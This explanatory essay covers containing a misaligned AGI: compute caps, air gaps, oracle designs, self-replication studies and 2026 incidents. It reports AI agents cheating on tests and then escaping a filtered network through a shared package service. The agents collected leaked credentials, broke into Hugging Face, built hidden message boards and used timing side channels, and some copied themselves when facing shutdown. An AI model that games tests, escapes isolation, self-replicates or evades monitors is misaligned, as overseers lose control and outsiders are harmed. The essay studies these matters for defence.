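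These percentages are very uncertain. In the companion essay *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, the model's author puts little weight on them as predictions, partly because a 3–4% increase in how effectively uncooperative work spreads itself would tip the system into full takeover.

### A minimum size for take-off

The strongest theoretical case for starting small comes from a model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) in which AI agents do better in groups. The paper models a population of misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents.

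If each agent works alone, the initial number of agents doesn't determine whether the population grows or shrinks. In each interval, an agent succeeds with probability q and, if it does, adds κ new agents on average, while the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The population grows if κq is greater than μ and shrinks if it is smaller. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports a similar result for unapproved AI tools in a firm, some of which create more tools. Their number stays bounded if the firm retires them faster than existing ones create new ones.

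Collaboration changes this, because a larger group is more likely to succeed. Suppose a group of size N_ref succeeds with probability p_ref, and the population needs a success probability of p_crit = μ/κ to replace its losses. The critical size is then

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

where β measures how much agents gain from working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time, and β is 0.035. A population of 16 shrinks, while one above about 463 grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

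The threshold is hard to locate and can move, so developers can't be sure of staying well below it. If they could, a limit on the number of agents would do much more than give them extra time. By the same formula, if a better model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 90. Crawley and Tanaka also estimated β at 0.025 to 0.069, using published results on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. That range alone puts the threshold anywhere from about 1,780 down to 88. The estimates use only three group sizes, the largest of which is 16, and the test doesn't measure whether agents can set up more agents.

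Developers already run much larger groups of agents for other work. OpenAI used about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers increase populations gradually, in controlled environments, and re-estimate the threshold for each new generation of models. They also say that nobody has yet observed such a take-off, and that their model doesn't establish whether current populations are near one.

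### What the models leave out

None of the three models puts a ceiling on growth, although customers, computers and gullible people all run out eventually. A ceiling below R* would make the AGI fail no matter what it started with, and one slightly above R* would slow the end of its growth, giving people more time to catch it. Leaving out ceilings therefore overstates the danger from the AGI, but it barely changes how much a small start matters, because the slowdown comes at the end and is almost the same whether the AGI began with $5 or $5,000.

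Defenders also learn, which makes a delay more valuable than it is in the first model. In the table row where h/g is 0.1, the thousand-fold cut halves the AGI's chance. If the detection rate started at the same level but rose by its original amount every ten months, the cut would multiply the AGI's chance by 0.09 instead of 0.50, because the extra ten months would come when people were best at catching it. But an AGI could learn too. In EleutherAI's model, evasion methods accumulate alongside monitoring methods, and if evasion improves faster, delay helps the AGI.

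Catching some AGIs may also leave behind the ones that are hardest to catch. Cadotte compares this to antimicrobial treatment, which can clear susceptible germs while resistant strains survive. In the models, every AGI is equally easy to catch, so they overstate how much a longer wait will help against the survivors.

Finally, large holdings can protect an AGI. A rich AGI could pay for lawyers, keep copies in several countries, or become so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. This is the reverse of the second model, and it makes a small start matter much more. If the detection rate falls as the AGI grows, as k/R for some constant k, the chance of success is roughly e^(−k/(gR₀)). An AGI with a 99.9% chance of success starting from $5,000 would have only a 37% chance starting from $5, and one with a 99% chance from $5,000 would have almost none from $5. But people would have to catch it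 early, because an AGI that survived its first few doublings would become steadily harder to stop.

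## Air gaps: what isolation stops and what still gets through

Cutting an AGI's starting money mostly delays its growth, but an air gap might prevent that growth entirely. How much an air gap protects depends on how complete the isolation is and on what people carry out of the room.

People often use "air gap" loosely. In a true air gap, no cable or wireless link joins the computer to any outside network, so data crosses only when somebody carries it. A filtered network is connected but allows only certain traffic, such as downloads from an approved list of software. A sandbox restricts only the software running inside it, and the computer may still be online.

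Someone can check a true air gap by inspecting the machine and removing its wireless hardware. Relying on a filtered network or a sandbox means trusting a lot of software to enforce the rules correctly, even against a program that is searching for mistakes. In 2026, AI models got past filtered networks and sandboxes several times, but none of the best-known cases involved a true air gap.

### Three ways out of a locked room

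The company with one server and one operator has a true air gap. Its AGI could still affect the outside world through technical faults, the people who look after the machine, and the work it does for the company.

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed in 2014 that software on a disconnected computer could use the display cable as a radio transmitter to send data to a phone a few metres away. But the phone needed special software to pick up the signal, so the method works only with an accomplice outside.

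After Lampson, computer security specialists tried to limit how fast data could leak through hidden channels. The US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for secure computers, the Orange Book, treated hidden channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and those faster than 100 bits per second as high-speed. At 100 bits per second, a 16-character password would leak in just over a second, but an AGI that filled one terabyte would need about 2,500 years to send out a copy of itself. Slow channels are therefore impractical for copying an AGI out, but fast enough for it to pass a short message to anyone who is listening.

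People still have to replace an air-gapped machine's failed disks, install updates and bring in data. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached equipment with no internet connection at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, most likely on a USB drive. Outsiders were trying to get something in, but a drive taken into a room usually comes out again, and it could carry data out with it. An AGI might also persuade its operator to help it, which an air gap does not prevent.

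Better shielding and stricter rules about drives would reduce both of these risks. They would not stop the AGI's work from crossing the air gap, because the company built the AGI to produce that work.

### The output people want

The more people use a machine's answers, the more the machine can affect what they do. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines the extreme case of burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. That AI would be safe, but nobody could use it.

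Suppose an AI is sealed in concrete, with a single wire to the outside that can carry only "yes" or "no". This very limited oracle could still be quite useful. Researchers could ask it, for example, whether a new drug is safe enough to test on people. But if it wrongly answered yes, the volunteers might die. Even one bit can do serious harm, because its effect depends on the decision people base on it.

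The yes-or-no rule still gives real protection, because the machine can't raise a new subject or suggest a plan. If people ask it 20 questions and act on the answers, it can steer them to any of about a million (2²⁰) courses of action, but people will have written all of them. People can also refuse to ask any question to which a wrong answer would be disastrous, though they can't ask for an idea that nobody has had yet.

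A machine that designs inventions can supply that idea, and so it writes the options as well as choosing between them. When the company asks its AGI for a cheaper manufacturing process, it might get a 50-page plan. The engineers can test the plan, but suppose 1,024 different plans would pass every test they know how to run. The AGI can then pick whichever of them suits its own aims, perhaps one that makes the factory depend on software only the AGI understands. In general, if M answers would pass, the AGI has

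log₂ M

bits of influence that the tests don't control, which is 10 bits in this case. Better tests make M smaller. For some problems M is 1, as when people ask for the smallest prime factor of a large number. For an invention, nobody knows what all the acceptable answers are, or they would hardly need a machine to invent one.

Software is an even wider channel, since the warehouse repair puts the AGI's own code on outside machines without any network connection.

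An isolated AI is useful only if its answers change what somebody does, and through those changes it affects the world. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point about running an AI inside a simulated world from which no information escapes. *On Controllability of AI* quotes his view that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless", and concludes that confinement is unlikely to succeed. The argument does not establish that conclusion. A useful machine will always have some influence on the world, but a little influence may be harmless, and people can choose which questions to ask and how carefully to check the answers.

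Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined these choices in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a study of oracles. One precaution they considered was resetting the oracle after every question, so that it would learn less about the people questioning it and find it harder to spread a plan over many answers. But an oracle that worked out what its operators were doing could allow for the resets, for example by putting something in one answer that the operators would later feed back to it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but would still be potentially dangerous.

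### What the impossibility proof leaves open

An air gap needs no checker, so the proof that no perfect checker for harmful programs can exist does not show that air gaps fail. The proof is also about all possible programs at once. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and that the state of the world includes every input such a program could take. *On Controllability of AI* accepts the proof but notes that it covers only arbitrary programs.

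A problem with no general solution can still have many easy cases. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever finish, but it is easy to see a program that only adds two numbers will finish.

The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory, but real servers have a fixed amount. A machine with n bits of memory and no new input can be in at most 2ⁿ different states, so within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or start repeating itself. Somebody could in principle run it to find out which, but this is impractical because even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. People will struggle to predict what an AGI will do because it is very complicated, whether or not Turing's proof applies.

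An air gap also guarantees much less than the checker in the proof, which would have to predict harm by any route, including bad advice that someone follows years later. An air gap only keeps one computer off every network, so even a perfect one doesn't stop that computer from giving a harmful answer.

### Removing the reason to reach outside

If some influence always gets out, developers could try to build an AGI that gains nothing from it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe a theoretical design of this kind in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their AGI shares a sealed room with an operator and works in episodes of m steps. The operator gives it a reward at each step, and it tries to maximise only the total for the current episode:

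r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m

If the operator leaves the room, the episode ends.

Suppose this AGI could hide something in a factory plan that would give it control of the factory next month. The episode would be over by then, so that control would add nothing to its total reward. The AGI has no reason to do this, because the effort could go toward earning rewards today. It might still flatter the operator into giving higher rewards, since it would receive those inside the room, before the episode ends.

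But the AGI has to learn from experience what its reward is. It could theorize that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is whatever number ends up in a certain file, which somebody could change next year. Both theories fit everything the AGI has seen so far, but an AGI that believed the second would have a reason to care about the outside world.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AGI favour theories that take less memory to compute. They assume that an accurate theory needs more memory if it tracks what happens outside after the episode than if it covers only the room. They prove that, with a strong enough penalty on memory, the AGI will almost certainly end up with theories that give it no interest in the outside. The AGI also learns by sometimes letting a human mentor act in its place, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

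This is an ingenious way to get useful output, because the operator can carry the AGI's work out of the room without giving the AGI any reason to corrupt it. But the proof holds only if the room is really sealed during each episode, the correct theory is among those the AGI considers, and the assumption about memory is true. The result also describes what happens eventually, so it guarantees little about the early episodes, and the algorithm would need far too much computation to run. Nobody has shown that today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of text about the outside world, would behave the same way.

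Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a simpler method in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Suppose people ask an oracle for next week's copper price. The system picks one answer in a hundred at random, hides it from everyone until the week is over, then scores the oracle on how close that answer was. The oracle gets no score for the answers people read, so it gains nothing by using them to move the price. This method suits forecasts better than inventions, since people usually have to read a design and build it before they can tell whether it works.

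### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

The best evidence about isolation in practice comes from OpenAI, which used a filtered network, a much less strict setup than any of these proposals. The company was training and testing new models in sandboxes, many of which had no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that could go online to fetch software packages for them.

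OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on May 12, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI meant these agents to work separately, but others found such notes and began to reply, turning the service into a message board. On May 26, an agent used the service to reach the internet.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident did not know how much it mattered. That incident began on July 4, when the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board, but by July 8 the agents were back online with a new one.

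Many of the agents were taking a very difficult test of breaking into software, and they started to look for the answers elsewhere.

- On July 9, an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform.
- On July 10, an agent gathered 14 login credentials for Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. The owners had accidentally left them exposed online.
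- On July 11, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- On July 12, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of its machines.
- From July 13, they turned back to OpenAI's internal networks, and on July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster.

An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and 11 days after the agents got back online. The agents had taken only four days to get from a rebuilt package service to administrator-level access at another company, so during that period they gained resources much faster than OpenAI detected what they were doing.

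Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated and produced a 91-page analysis. OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own investigation.

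This is the clearest real example so far of an AI turning few resources into many. Each agent began with one task and one sandbox. By sharing what they found, the agents pooled the work and computing power of separate runs, divided the labour and gained access to machines nobody had given them. They did this without spending money or persuading any person.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect credentials, information and access that might be useful to the group. This is roughly the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and it came from agents whose only aim was to pass a test. Other agents read the message board, decided that the group was doing something wrong and left. Some even took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

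The agents went furthest when they had no honest way to succeed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A month before publishing these figures, OpenAI warned in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a long-running model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

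Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but expected the grading program to check how they had found it. It didn't, so the days they spent breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores. OpenAI now trains its models to recognise an impossible task and either ask for help or stop.

The models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. The case is therefore better evidence of what such models can do than of how often the public versions would do it.

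### Isolation that was never there

The other incidents of 2026 vary a great deal in how much isolation the developers had tried to impose.

OpenAI's next failure was a simple mistake. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 20 a badly configured server let one of the company's in-house models get online during a training run. The model then contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* by the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026). By then, OpenAI had been strengthening its isolation for two months.

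The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave its agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. 程 reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI paused its riskiest tests in response and resumed most of its testing at the end of September with tighter controls on internet access.

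Anthropic's models also had a live internet connection. The company reported on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website, according to The Business Times in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

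| Case | What the developers had set up | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | A filtered network that OpenAI had tested | Agents found unknown flaws, got online and entered Hugging Face's systems |
| OpenAI, September 20 | A restricted network with a configuration mistake | A model got online and contacted an outside chatbot |
| AISI, reported in August | Deliberate internet access | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs |
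| Anthropic, reported October 9 | Live internet access, with restrictions on its use | Claude took unintended actions on real websites |

Only the first row shows models defeating isolation that was working as its developers intended. The second shows that isolation may not be working when its developers think it is. The AISI and Anthropic cases involve models that already had a connection, so they don't show how hard it is to get one.

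None of these organisations had used an air gap. A true air gap has no package service for agents to misuse and no network server for someone to configure badly. But people have to maintain it for years, and they make mistakes. If there were a 5% chance each month that somebody accidentally left a connection open, the chance of at least one mistake in two years would be about 71%. The 5% figure is only an illustration, but even a careful company would find it hard to keep the real figure at zero.

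### Training without the live internet

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, describes the resulting "great cost and delays to frontier research". By then, the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, its largest planned run was on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI lost another 11 days because of the September mistake.

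In October, OpenAI went further and removed live internet access from all training of its most advanced models. The models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. 程 explains that they still need to practise finding information, using websites and operating software so that their training resembles the work they will do later. A stored copy is an imperfect substitute because some functions don't work, such as placing an order on a saved shop page.

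Even this is not a true air gap. Constantin reports that full isolation is not yet possible, because the tests need some outside connections to run and to be monitored. Monitoring makes isolation harder, since staff who want to see quickly what a model is doing need a connection to it, and each connection must be secured.

OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its strongest models try to break it. The models generated hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, and found flaws. Some escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them. Others passed messages between separate machines by slightly changing the timing of shared hardware. When OpenAI began to monitor that channel, the models moved to shared storage, according to 程.

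The timing channel is close to one that Lampson described in 1973. A lone AGI in a sealed room may have nobody to receive a message sent this way, but when a company runs thousands of agents side by side, each agent has many potential accomplices. The company then has to isolate the agents from each other as well as from the outside.

OpenAI sent fixes for the flaws to the makers of the affected software. It reported that its agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. The company therefore presents isolation as needing constant testing, and intends to keep training offline until it has better safeguards.

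Isolating a training run does not keep the model away from the public, because the model is the run's useful output. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that its research settings differ from the ones its customers use, and that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. That is a good reason to isolate the model during training, when people know least about how it will behave. But once training is over, the company copies the model onto machines that serve the public. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI accordingly relies on sandboxes during research, and on alignment tests, monitoring and other safeguards once people start using a model. If a misaligned model behaved well throughout its training, OpenAI would release it, so the model would not need to escape.

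### Whether developers will box an AI

By 2025, boxing had come to seem rather outdated. *If Anyone Builds It* says that developers won't box advanced AI, and that fifteen years earlier sceptics had thought nobody would be foolish enough to give such a system much freedom. The book's claim about developers fairly described the industry over the next year. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service that could reach the internet, while AISI and Anthropic gave models live internet access during tests.

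The incidents partly changed this. Within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts thought air-gapped testing might become necessary for the models best at hacking. By the end of October, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access, and Anthropic had removed live access from all its internal evaluations. Developers were willing to accept considerable expense and delay for isolation, at least after a public embarrassment.

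The forecast "They won't" was too pessimistic about training and testing, but it has held up much better for the models that people use. Customers pay for models that can search the web, answer email and repair software on working machines, and neither company has proposed isolating those models again.

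## One server: compute limits, copying and switching off

A company that doesn't want to seal its AGI in a room can still cap the AGI's compute. The cap limits how fast the AGI thinks, how many copies of it run at once and whether it can train a successor, but even a slow AGI can recommend a harmful plan.

### From 300 million copies to 80

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of a human-level AI its makers could run. The calculation, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes that such an AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Dividing one by the other gives the running time that the training effort could have paid for:

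10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

This is about 300 million years, so if the makers used as much computing to run the AI as they had used to train it, they could run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky puts this at more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

One server has far less computing power. An H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and a large server usually holds eight. On Karnofsky's figures, that is enough to run 80 copies, or fewer in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Eighty copies working without rest could do the work of a useful company, but they would be too few to outnumber people.

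Training a successor is even less feasible, since the same server would need about four million years to perform 10³⁰ operations. An AGI could try a method that needs less compute, teaching a smaller or blank model, but this has worked badly so far. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had a very small language model generate text and trained a blank model of the same design on it. After about two days on one rented chip, the new model had recovered only a third of the original's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks. Hintze's best estimate is that with more training, recovery would level off at about 41%, because much of what a model has learned rarely appears in the text it generates.

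Copying a trained model takes far less compute than training one. The model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, so copying the file copies the model. The quickest way for an AGI on one server to multiply is therefore to copy that file to someone else's machine.

### What one server can run

The file has to fit in the chips' memory. Developers often store each parameter in one byte, so a model with a billion parameters takes up about a gigabyte. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, for various dangers. The largest of these, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1,000 billion parameters, so it needs about 1,000 gigabytes. An H200, the H100's successor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. The model just fits, with some room left for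 the work in progress.

Hintze estimates that renting one H200 for two days costs $100 to $200, so the whole server would cost $400 to $800 a day. The table compares this with two smaller models, using hardware prices from Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. It also includes a commercial model of 5 trillion parameters. Some of the largest commercial models are thought to exceed that size, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

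| Model | Memory for the weights | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | About 27 GB | One A100 | $24–48 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | About 119 GB | Two H100s | $120–192 |
| Kimi K2 | About 1,000 GB | Eight H200s | $400–800 |
| A model with 5 trillion parameters | About 5,000 GB | 36 H200s | $1,800–3,600 |

The last model would not fit on one server unless its developers compressed it drastically, so a single-server limit restricts which AI a company can run as well as how much of it. But once a model fits, one copy of its weights can serve many conversations at once. The server could run dozens of agents from that copy, and they could divide a job among themselves.

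### Why the same server allows more each year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less hardware. Air and colleagues asked several models to copy themselves onto another machine. Qwen3.5-35B, running on a single A100, failed in all 25 tries. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, with the same number of parameters and the same kind of chip, succeeded in 4 of 31. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48.

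A fixed hardware cap therefore gets looser over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A server that can run 80 human-level workers today could run 640 in three years with the same chips. To keep the cap equally strict, a company has to remeasure what the server can do with each new model, and may have to remove chips.

Nobody knows how many operations a second human-level ability requires. Byrnes thinks that 10¹⁴ would probably be enough for an AGI to think as well and as fast as a person. That is within reach of a good gaming graphics card. Karnofsky uses the same figure, but the report he was working from, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, has a central estimate ten times higher, at 10¹⁵. If each human-level worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the eight-chip server could run eight of them instead of 80. If each needs 10¹⁷, the server could run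 one, at about a twelfth of human speed.

These figures come largely from comparisons with the brain, which may be a poor guide to software that works differently. This uncertainty makes it hard to set a cap, because a server that is far too small for an AGI by one estimate could run many of them by another.

### Getting onto other machines

An AGI could get more compute by renting it or by breaking into other computers. Karnofsky notes that customers don't generally have to show up in person to rent server time, though they do have to pay. Breaking in requires no money, and it has been easier for researchers to test.

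*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the ability to acquire resources, make copies and cope with new challenges. The researchers, whose evaluations team later became METR, tested their agents on 12 tasks, and the agents could complete only the easiest.

Models improved quickly after that. AISI's RepliBench benchmark splits self-replication into 20 families of smaller tasks, such as obtaining compute or setting up a model on a new machine. Air and colleagues report that by early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. They also cite AISI's finding that measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

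An agent that does well on each step of a task can still fail at the whole task. If it completes each of six steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete all six only 26% of the time. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates a model's ability to replicate by combining its success rates on sub-tasks in roughly this way. The estimate could be too low, since an agent may retry a step it fails, or too high, since small errors at one step can cause problems at the next.

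*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole process by telling 32 AI systems to make a separate, working copy of themselves, with ten tries each. Eleven succeeded at least once. Larger models did better, with success rates of 10% at 14 billion parameters and 70% at 123 billion. But the researchers gave the systems access to the target machine, which was a walled-off part of the same physical server. The experiment therefore tested whether the systems could complete a difficult software installation, but not whether they could have gained access on their own.

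Agents tested by Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade also had to break into a second machine before moving a model's weights onto it and starting the model.

| Model | Released | Success rate when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

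GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15% of its 82 runs, partly because it refused in 46 of them. The open-weight models in the experiment copied themselves, but the commercial models could not reach their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, and copied an open-weight model instead.

In one demonstration, researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and each copy went on to the next target, in Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

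That result was better than usual for the model. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% for the second link in a chain and 6% for the third. The number of copies could still grow at these rates, since an agent that succeeds 6% of the time and takes an hour over each attempt will make a new copy about every 17 hours. But it needs a steady supply of targets, and the researchers had provided easy ones. They told the agent which machine to attack, put a suitable chip in it, planted one simple weakness and left out the defences that a real company would have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that have the right chips and are easy to break into.

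### Worms that carry a model

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes one that gets round the shortage of suitable chips. The worm, tested in an isolated virtual network, was directed by a language model small enough for one graphics chip. According to the research blog CleverHans, infected machines without such a chip sent their questions to infected machines that had one, so most of the machines didn't need to run the model. A complete attack succeeded about 37% of the time, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). When an attempt failed, other copies could keep trying the same target until one got in.

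Anthropic published a more ambitious study in October. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, considered whether a self-copying AI could run on cheap household devices. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes.

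In a separate experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and released an AI worm on one of them. When GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, controlled the worm, it reached all eight machines in four out of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expected models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

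Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. GLM-5.2 directed the spread, but according to 华尔街见闻 the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters, and models that small could not yet manage the whole process by themselves. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a capable model can set up another model on unfamiliar machines, but it provides little evidence about whether a population of small models could keep itself going.

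Even a successful infection would yield little compute. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' calculation that a network of two million hijacked devices, about the size of a real one called Kimwolf, would match about 40 H100s, or five large servers. An AGI that spread this way would be hard to remove, but the compute it gained would be split across many very slow devices.

### How well models can break in

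All the replication studies used easy targets or none, so how widely their results apply depends on how well models do against harder ones. Liu and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested models available in January 2026 on hacking exercises. The models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from their own mistakes. AISI has built two practice networks to measure how well models can carry an attack through many steps.

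The Shanghai result dates from before the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That month, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed what it called a containment failure, in which Claude broke into three real organisations during tests. These companies had real defences. Nobody has published a comparable demonstration of a frontier model copying its own weights out and running them elsewhere, but it would be unwise to rely on an AGI being unable to break into other systems.

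### One switch and many copies

An operator can stop everything on a single server by cutting its power. This is an excellent safeguard while there is only one copy of the AGI. After the AGI has copied itself elsewhere, turning off the original leaves the copies running. Air and colleagues point out that people would have to disable every one of them.

People have to find every copy, because any that remain can make more. If they have a 95% chance of finding each copy, they have about a 60% chance of finding all of them when there are ten, and about a 0.6% chance when there are a hundred. This assumes that the copies hide independently, which is too pessimistic if they all use the same trick and people discover it. However, the copies in Palisade's experiment chose different settings and different ways of moving files without anyone asking them to.

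Copies would probably also have time to spread before anyone detected them. Replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, while the security company Mandiant reported that businesses took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. In 10 days, an agent making one attempt an hour with a 6% success rate would produce about 14 copies, not counting any that those copies made.

The computer worm Conficker shows how hard it can be to remove every copy of a program. It began to spread in late 2008, after Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness it used, and was still on hundreds of thousands of machines years later. But it did far less damage than people had feared. A program can survive for a long time without becoming powerful, and an AGI with a few forgotten copies on old machines would be a nuisance until it found some way to grow.

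An AI that could escape its off switch may not try to. Pan and colleagues gave some systems an unrelated task and let them discover that people planned to shut them down. In some trials, the systems copied themselves to another machine without being told to. Air and colleagues cite another study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. AISI, however, reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. In most replication experiments, researchers told the models to copy themselves, so the rising success rates are evidence of ability rather than inclination.

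### What makes copying difficult

The best natural protection against a model copying itself is its size. Hintze thinks a current large model would be easy to detect if it spread covertly. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would look suspicious. One of them thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself for now, because of the resources it needs.

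A model's size alone wouldn't delay copying for long. Kimi K2's 1,000 gigabytes would take a little over two hours to send over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second. Air and colleagues note that staff at companies that work with AI move files like this all the time.

A cap on outgoing data makes a model's size matter much more. If the company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave its server, Kimi K2 would need 100 days to get out, and Qwen3.5-122B would need 12. The operator would have much longer to notice a steady stream of unrequested data. The cap would hardly restrict the company's normal use, because the answers people want are usually small. A year of written reports takes up less space than a film. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in 2025 to make its models harder to steal, and such limits work equally well against a model that tries to copy itself out.

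Limits on copying weights off a server don't work for models that are already public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights to the new machine from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own. An AGI with secret weights could do something similar by installing a public model elsewhere and leaving it instructions. The AGI itself would not have escaped, though, and the public model would be less capable and might refuse the instructions or follow them badly.

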